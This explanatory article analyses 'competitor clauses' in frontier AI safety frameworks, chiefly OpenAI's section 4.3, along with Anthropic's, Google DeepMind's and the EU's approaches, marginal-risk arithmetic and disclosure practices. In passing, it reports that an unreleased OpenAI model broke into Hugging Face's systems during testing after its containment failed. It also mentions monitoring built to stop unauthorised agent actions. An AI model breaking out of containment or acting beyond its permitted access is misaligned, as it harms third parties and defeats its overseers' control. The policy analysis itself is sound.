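# Judging whether a competitor's AI system is comparable and lacks comparable safeguards

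## Safety rules that depend on what a competitor does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which protections a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, dates the practice to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. The promises were voluntary, but legislators have since introduced some requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

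A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger protections, called safeguards. These cover misuse by customers, theft of the model, and harmful behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

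Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, for example, a model reaches the High level when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by running whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft, have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before staff use it on a large scale. A model can reach the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

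The rule first applied to a real case in August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

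Protections like these are expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and acknowledged that the new security standards had delayed its research. A rival that does without such measures saves money and time, and may still release an equally dangerous model. Some frameworks therefore contain a competitor clause, a provision whose effect depends on what another developer has done. Before relying on one, a developer has to make a trigger finding, which is a conclusion that the situation described in the clause exists.

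### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI added its clause as section 4.3 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. The clause covers cases where another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three areas "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". OpenAI reasons that this could limit the benefit of its own safeguards and raise the baseline risk, meaning the risk of severe harm that already exists because of other developers' systems.

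If someone planning a biological attack can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents very little. The rival's model makes the world more dangerous, but it reduces the marginal risk, which is the risk that OpenAI's own decision adds to the baseline.

The reasoning holds only to the extent that the two models are substitutes. OpenAI's model may have far more users than the rival's, or be better at the one step an attacker is stuck on. The rival may also fix its safeguards a month later, and OpenAI's weaker ones would then be the problem. A high baseline risk therefore does not by itself make the marginal risk small, and someone has to estimate how much risk another poorly guarded model would add.

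If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred, it "could adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires. Section 4.3 does not define rigorous confirmation, list acceptable evidence, or set a required degree of certainty. The word "could" also allows OpenAI to confirm the scenario and leave its safeguards unchanged. Any adjustment must stay within the capability area concerned, so weak cyber protections at a rival do not entitle OpenAI to relax its rules on biological weapons.

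Three conditions limit the adjustment. OpenAI must first assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This test is demanding because it covers the total risk, not merely OpenAI's share of it. But OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is high, so a change that led to more smaller-scale attacks could still pass.

OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment under section 4.3. The clause sets no deadline for this and doesn't specify what the announcement should contain.

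The last condition requires the company to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to share information to validate that claim. OpenAI says this is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The minimum level of protection therefore depends on what the rival does. If the rival had almost no safeguards, nearly any level of protection would satisfy the condition, and only the assessment of overall risk would limit how far the company could lower its own.

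If several developers adopt the same clause, the floor keeps them from driving each other's safeguards down, as long as they judge each other correctly. Only the company with stronger safeguards can lower them, and it has to stop while they are still stronger than its rival's. But if a company underrates its rival's safeguards, it may unknowingly lower its own below them, which gives the rival valid grounds to lower its safeguards too.

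The wording is especially hard to apply at the Critical level. The clause requires a comparison with the safeguards OpenAI has "committed to", but version 2 has no safeguard standard for Critical models, only an instruction to halt until one exists. OpenAI would have to define that standard before it could compare a rival's Critical system with its own commitments.

The day after publication, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", could now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This fairly describes the direction of the change, and the clause does extend to Critical systems, but the rival must also lack comparable safeguards and the three conditions must hold. Safety and security experts were divided over the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

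OpenAI's summary of its framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a developer that "releases" a high-risk system, while section 4.3 of the framework also covers a developer that builds one without releasing it. The difference matters a good deal because outsiders can test a released model but may not know that an unreleased one exists.

### Competitors in ordinary release decisions

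Section 4.3 is an exception to the normal rules, but Section 4.2, which has attracted less attention, makes competitors part of those rules. It governs how the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a proposed release are sufficient. The group considers how capable the model is, what severe harm it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that risk, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models".

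Section 4.2 sets a lower standard of evidence than section 4.3. Public evidence may consist of little more than a competitor's own account of its protections, and OpenAI does not require the group to confirm it rigorously. Section 4.2 also does not repeat the promise to stay more protective than the other developer or the duty to announce an adjustment. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes.

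Section 4.2 requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even if a rival has already matched the system being released. The section leaves open whether a high baseline calls for more caution or less. If other companies' models have already stretched the people who defend hospitals and power grids, that could be a reason for more caution. Still, the provision gives a competitor's behaviour some influence on every judgement of sufficiency, even if no one makes a trigger finding.

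The capability thresholds are more stable. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model released by a rival in 2026 does not change the baseline. OpenAI's next model would still count as High, and the rival's conduct would matter only in deciding which protections OpenAI applies.

### Where the idea came from, and how others have written it

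Competitor clauses are about as old as safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the original proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies", as the first frameworks were called. METR's early writing on these policies discussed escape clauses, and so did Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of the policies who later joined Anthropic. They worried that an unconditional promise to stop would hold back careful developers while careless ones carried on.

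Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has addressed the problem since its first version, published in September 2023. In that version, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

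Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, made it considerably easier for Anthropic to reduce its required safeguards in response to another developer. That developer no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic could act if the other developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause of the following spring uses the same reasoning, but OpenAI promised to remain more protective than its rival instead of promising to argue for rules that would bind everyone.

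In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite. The new policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Competitors' conduct, previously addressed in an exception, is now part of the policy's basic structure. Appendix A covers three scenarios involving competitors and sets standards for the evidence about them. Anthropic also acknowledges there that it will often lack the information it would need.

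Version 3 commits Anthropic to delaying development if it considers itself to be in the lead and the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Like the earlier clauses, this commitment depends on what competitors have done, but it requires the developer to be more careful, whereas OpenAI's section 4.3 allows it to be less careful. A company that would rather not slow down has reason to judge a rival's safeguards weak under a clause like OpenAI's, and to judge a rival strong and close behind under one like Anthropic's.

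Anthropic has since amended version 3, but its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 (the last from May 2026) list no change to the provisions on competitors. The most closely related amendment is a clarification in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic released version 3.4 in July.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a broader approach. It warned that some protections do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It named no scenario that the company had to confirm first and set no minimum comparable to OpenAI's, so Google DeepMind had more freedom than OpenAI or Anthropic, and outsiders had less to check.

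Other companies have put the comparison into the threshold itself. In its framework of February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. Amazon's framework of the same month covered help that goes materially beyond public research and existing tools. Unlike the competitor clause in section 4.3, these tests apply even if no rival lacks safeguards, but their effect can be similar. Once a rival has made a dangerous ability widely available, the next model with that ability may no longer count as unique or as a material advance on existing tools, so it might never reach the threshold that makes safeguards mandatory. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline, which doesn't shift when rivals release new models.

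### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

The future of section 4.3 has been uncertain since August 18, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework and that it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and Astra was close to the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the plan as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The announcement included no draft or date and did not mention competitors.

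The old framework stayed in use in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, using the definition from version 2 (*Path to Astra*, 2026), although in version 2 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. As of early December 2026, no replacement for version 2 is known, so section 4.3 is the latest known wording of OpenAI's clause. It is unclear whether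 OpenAI will keep the clause in the rewrite.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, has no such clause. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, even if a competitor has behaved worse. Competitors can still figure in OpenAI's risk assessments, which may draw on market analyses and experience with other deployed models. The framework also defines harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

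The two documents overlap, and the highest cyber tier in the newer one repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Therefore, even if OpenAI concluded that weaker safeguards did not meaningfully raise the risk of thousands of deaths and made an adjustment under section 4.3, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable by the lower measure of harm it uses for regulators.

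### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer is known to have invoked such a rule. OpenAI has not announced an adjustment, which is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one, because section 4.3 allows adjustments only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges them.

OpenAI defended the planned release of Astra entirely by reference to its own protections. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It did not mention a competitor's weaker safeguards or an adjustment under section 4.3. Astra would have been an obvious occasion for such an adjustment, because the model had reached the highest threshold and the safeguards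 were taking up OpenAI's time and computing power.

The clean record is weaker evidence about the less visible ways competitors can affect safety rules. Under section 4.2, the baseline risk from other companies' models may have influenced a decision without a separate announcement. A developer can also change its framework without proving anything about a particular rival. Anthropic had a clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, but it is not known to have used that clause before it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

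## What a developer would have to show

OpenAI's clause reads as if a developer had one thing to confirm. In practice, it would have to establish five:

1. The competitor's system exists or, where the danger comes from outside users, the competitor has released it.
2. The system has crossed the same capability threshold.
3. Its safeguards are materially weaker than the developer's own.
4. The baseline risk has risen as a result.
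5. Relaxing the developer's own safeguards would add little to that risk.

Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm only what the competitor has built and how weakly it is protected. OpenAI can rely on its own judgement about the effects on risk. But the reasoning behind the clause fails if any of the five claims is false. For example, an unreleased model on a well-secured server may be dangerous and poorly filtered without giving any outside attacker new help.

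*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the work into three steps: assessing the rival's capability, its safeguards and the effect on total risk. According to the brief, no company's safety framework explains how the company would carry out these steps. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, to which they have full access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

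### How the doubts add up

Suppose the competitor has released its system, so nobody doubts that it exists, and the developer is 90% sure of each of the other four propositions. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves about a one in three chance that at least one is false. If the system's existence is also only 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 59%.

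The propositions are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. With four propositions at 90% each, the joint probability can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the propositions are always either all true or all false, and 60% if no two are ever false at once, because the four 10% chances of error then add up to 40%.

Some of the dependence helps the developer. If a widely available model is dangerous and unguarded, the baseline risk has almost certainly risen. If the probability that it has risen is 99% instead of 90%, the joint probability goes up from 66% to 72%.

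A dangerous model may be less likely to have weak safeguards, because a company whose model has just become dangerous has more reason to protect it than it had with its earlier models. If a rival's previous releases had hardly any safeguards, a developer may be 90% sure that the new model's safeguards are weak too. But the developer needs the probability that they are weak *given that* the new model is dangerous. If that is 70% and the other probabilities stay at 90%, the joint probability is 51%.

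The evidence for both conclusions may also come from a single source. If one leaked document describes both the rival's test results and its missing filters, the developer should not count it as two independent confirmations, since a forged or outdated document would undermine both conclusions.

### When two systems are comparable

A developer could call two systems comparable because they have crossed the same threshold, get similar test scores, or pose a similar risk in use. OpenAI's clause uses a threshold, so the company does not have to rank the two models. But its High level covers a wide range, from a model that only just gives a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen to one that falls just short of helping an expert design a new pathogen.

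Companies also draw their thresholds in different places, so a rival's announcement that its model has reached a dangerous level does not show that it has reached OpenAI's. For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equal to giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold much higher, at models that could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or that plausibly help to double the pace of AI progress. A model could easily be High for OpenAI and still fall below Anthropic's threshold. Because OpenAI defines the level by the effect on its own researchers, it would have to guess how much a rival's unreleased model speeds up the rival's staff.

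Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework compares capabilities more directly. According to the excerpts Williams and colleagues reproduce, the company may adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Test scores, a natural way to judge this, reflect only what a model did with the prompts and tools it had in the test. The risk in use also depends on how many people use the model, which tools are connected to it, and how easily someone can remove its protections.

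Suppose a developer's model scores 80 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, a rival's scores 62, and the threshold is 60. The models are comparable if the standard is passing the threshold, but not if it is having similar scores. If anyone can download the rival's model for free and train it further on laboratory protocols, while the developer's model runs only on a monitored service, the rival's model may well be more dangerous in use despite its lower score.

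### When safeguards are weaker

"Comparable safeguards" is just as ambiguous. It could mean the same measures, measures that work equally well, or measures that leave the same remaining risk, and Section 4.3 does not specify which. OpenAI's framework accepts several ways of preventing malicious use: the model can refuse robustly, monitoring can catch abusers in time, or the company can give access only to people it trusts. It would be odd for OpenAI to rate a rival lower for choosing a different method from its own. Williams and colleagues also point out that companies can get equivalent results by implementing their techniques differently.

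In another invented case, a developer offers its model to the public and blocks 95% of attackers with filters and refusals. A rival with an equally capable model checks its customers' identities and turns away 97 of every 100 attackers. It has no filters, and its model blocks only 60% of those who get in. If 100 attackers try each service, five succeed against the developer's model. Three get into the rival's service, and on average 1.2 of them succeed.

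| Meaning of "comparable" | The developer | The rival | Verdict on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same measures | Filters and refusals | Refusals and identity checks | Weaker, if filters are essential |
| Same effectiveness once a user has access | Blocks 95% | Blocks 60% | Weaker |
| Same remaining risk | 5 successes | 1.2 successes | Stronger |

A developer that looked only at filters or block rates would cause a false trigger here. With open-weight models, the same methods can make a rival look safer than it is. A rival might train its model to refuse exactly as the developer's does, get the same test result, and then publish the weights. The remaining risk would still be greater, because users can train such protections away and the company cannot recall the copies, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

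Remaining risk best fits the purpose of a competitor clause, because the clause is about how much harm is likely in the world, but it is also the hardest thing for an outsider to observe. Anthropic uses a similarly broad idea in its current policy, where it promises, in certain circumstances, to match competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can tell from its best efforts. A developer should commit to one meaning before examining a rival, so that it can't choose the meaning that gives the answer it wants.

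### What relaxing the safeguards would add

The marginal risk of a decision is the total risk if the developer goes ahead minus the total risk if it does not. The following numbers are illustrative.

In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, 70 use a competitor's unprotected model and 30 use the developer's, which blocks 95% of them. All 70 of the competitor's users succeed, along with 1.5 of the developer's, for a total of 71.5. If the developer then relaxes its safeguards and blocks only 60%, 12 of its 30 attackers succeed and the total rises to 82. The developer is still far more protective than a competitor that blocks nobody, so it has kept its promise on that point, but the change has added 10.5 successful attacks.

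Now suppose the developer was wrong and the competitor also blocks 95%. Then only 5 attacks succeeded before the change, 3.5 through the competitor's model and 1.5 through the developer's. Relaxing the safeguards raises the total to 15.5, more than triple, and leaves the developer less protective than the competitor.

The increase is 10.5 in both cases because it depends only on the developer's own 30 attackers and the 35-point fall in its block rate. The competitor's safeguards change only its size relative to the total, which is about 15% in one case and 210% in the other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should express marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. By that standard, the competitor's weak safeguards do not excuse the developer's increase.

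This result depends on attackers never switching models. The example also assumes that the two models are equally capable, that everyone who is not blocked succeeds, that all attacks do equal harm, and that weaker safeguards attract no new attackers. Switching matters most, because the case for a competitor clause is that people blocked by one model will get the same help elsewhere. The table shows what happens if every attacker blocked by one model tries the other, and the first attempt does not affect the second model's chance of blocking them.

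| Competitor's true block rate | Do blocked attackers try the other model? | Successes before | Successes after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 71.5 | 82 | 10.5 |
| 0% | Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | No | 5 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| 95% | Yes | 9.75 | 43 | 33.25 |

If attackers can switch freely between models, relaxing a developer's safeguards is harmless when the developer is right that a competitor's comparable system lacks comparable safeguards. It is very damaging when the developer is wrong, because attackers blocked by the competitor will turn to the developer's weakened model. A developer therefore can't show that its adjustment is safe just by pointing out that attackers can switch. The more freely they can switch, the more harm results from misjudging the competitor's safeguards.

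Williams and colleagues doubt that switching is this easy. For misuse risk to stay the same, attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold. An attacker may pick the famous product over the unguarded one, or lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model. Someone who can use both may combine their different strengths.

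The substitution argument is even weaker for unintended harm. If a model gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people exposed, whatever another company's model does. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and say a second model could double the probability. That assumes the two risks are largely independent, and the second model adds less if both would fail for the same technical reason. Even so, a rival's failure to monitor its AI agents does not help keep the developer's own agents under control. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as weapons and cyberattacks.

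### The EU test for a similarly safe model

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a much more exact procedure for comparing two models. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes its safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Appendix 2 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, allows a company to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The company then need not arrange independent external evaluations of that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after its release.

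The model must pass three tests. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably make the model materially more dangerous. The code combines scores, safeguards and likely use, whereas OpenAI's clause relies on a shared threshold.

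The company also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including relevant details of its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The code assumes the company has this visibility if it developed the reference model itself or has all the information it would need to carry out a full risk assessment of that model, including the model's parameters.

The wording leaves some room to argue that less would be enough, but a developer with only a rival's system card and a paid account would be far from either situation. Even an open-weight model might not qualify automatically, since its parameters reveal little about how the company trained and tested it. The rule will be easiest to use between models from the same company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates it with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

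A company that wants the exemption but lacks information about the reference model must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. OpenAI's clause implies something similar, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than its rival, but it sets no deadline for restoring safeguards if the rival improves.

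A developer cannot use the EU test to justify copying a careless competitor. A reference model must either predate the code's publication or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the EU's AI Office. In both cases, the company must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. A model that could trigger OpenAI's clause would almost certainly fail this requirement. A developer can still borrow the code's standard of visibility, which gives some idea of how much it would need to know about a rival's system to make a proper comparison with its own.

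Elsewhere, the code does let a company rely on another developer's unprotected model. It waives the commitment to secure a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. The substitution argument is strong here, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the waiver applies only if the company's model is inferior; a roughly equal model does not qualify. It also does not cover misuse through the company's own service. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether EU rules allow comparisons with competitors for other safety measures.

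### Where marginal risk analysis came from, and its critics

Marginal risk became a common term in AI policy through the debate over open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting, describes a policy brief that urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this into a six-step method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of additional risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

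They wanted to correct a fault in the research. A researcher might show that an open model could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information was on Wikipedia. Four of the seven misuse analyses they reviewed offered no evidence of marginal risk. They added that these gaps did not make the earlier studies wrong, but that the studies did not show, on their own, that open models had made society less safe.

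The method is still in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm a model will do later, since users may weaken its protections through further training.

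Kapoor and colleagues asked whether publishing a model's weights makes society worse off. A competitor clause uses the same comparison to decide how much protection a company's own product needs, and many of the objections concern this use. One is that the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, contrasts two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. Each new model can look acceptable against the second baseline while the total risk becomes intolerable. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason.

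A fixed baseline avoids the problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses as its baseline a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. The risk from a rival's unguarded model therefore counts as risk added by AI, and a developer cannot use it to justify adding more.

Another objection to this reasoning is that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral case that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. The post also points out that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total goes up by 10%.

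A reader of the post gave an example of how a developer can add little risk even when the total risk is very high. In the example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe. The probability of disaster is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points.

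Other industries compare new risks with existing ones, but rarely in this way. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify its deployment decisions.

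Marginal risk is still useful, because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate and a comparison is often the best that anyone can do. The critics' strongest point is that a developer should not report the comparison alone. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. If the company relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to proceed when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how this affected its assessment. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and many critics would dispute the word "unavoidably", because they believe that developers and governments could still agree to reduce those risks.

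## What competitors disclose and what they keep secret

The competitor holds most of the evidence needed for a trigger finding. Some of that evidence is public, and new state laws are making more of it public. But companies publish far more about what their models can do than about how well they protect them.

### What an outsider can find out

The most detailed source is usually the system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each new family of models. A system card is fairly good evidence that the company ran the tests it describes, because many employees would notice an invented result. It is weaker evidence of the model's full ability, because the company chooses the tests and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out that ability through prompts, tools or further training.

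Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering the protections in use and the overall level of risk. Outside reviewers examine these reports, though METR's published review of Anthropic contains redactions. A rival judging Anthropic's safeguards would start with them, but it would have much less information about DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. None of the three had published even a safety framework when researchers gathered evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Publishing a framework would not show that a company had kept the promises in it.

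Incident disclosures can reveal more than a company would choose to publish. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, outsiders learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model with that ability and that its containment had failed. Such admissions are credible because they embarrass the company. But the number of incidents is a poor measure of a company's safeguards, because companies that monitor their models closely find more incidents.

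Anyone with an account can test a released model, but they can learn little about what the company does internally, such as whether staff investigate suspicious customers or how well it guards the model's weights. Some models are not on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so everyone else could read about it but not test it.

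Former employees and press leaks can supply facts that no official document covers. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalists with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed. But former employees' knowledge soon goes out of date, and many of them have signed agreements that discourage them from talking. The institute criticises Meta for enforcing such an agreement. A developer that hires a rival's engineer and uses the engineer's confidential knowledge in a trigger finding could also be sued over trade secrets.

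### What stays inside the company

A company can keep the existence of an unreleased model secret. It can also publish a score without the prompts, transcripts and failed attempts that would let others judge the score. It has good reason to withhold details of its security, since a full description would help thieves. Outsiders also rarely know how many of a company's staff use a new model, what they let it do, or who monitors it.

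These gaps matter most for OpenAI's threshold on AI research, which depends on how much a model speeds up a company's own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show this speedup and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Companies occasionally publish such evidence, as OpenAI did in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) when it reported its pretraining loss, a measure of how well its base models predict text. But a developer could not count on a rival to do the same when the information was needed.

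### How much companies disclose

Two projects regularly compare what AI companies disclose. One, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each asking whether the company discloses a particular fact. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney each got 14, and the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were in the middle.

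The average had been 58 the year before, but comparing the two scores overstates the decline because the team had replaced or altered all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. Companies did cooperate less. Only 30% of those the team contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website.

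The individual indicators are more useful for a trigger finding than the totals.

| What the company discloses about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for others to repeat its safeguard tests | 0 |

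Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason for this pattern is commercial, because good capability results attract customers while a report on risks may lead to lawsuits. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so it is more useful for understanding companies' disclosure habits than for assessing any model now on sale.

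The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and rates how good a company's practices are, not only whether they are public. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The researchers also sent each company a survey, which five returned. xAI did not return it, for the first time since the first edition. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both a C). Meta scored 1.32 and the other five scored below 1, with failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

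A failing grade from the institute is not reliable evidence that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. The institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, cannot independently verify what companies claim, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A careless company with a well-written framework could therefore score better than a careful one that publishes nothing. The institute also does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it.

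### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring some disclosure. All three laws place their main duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
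| What companies must publish | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Safety plan and transparency reports | Framework, risk summaries, audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California's law is the only one in force. Its text, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

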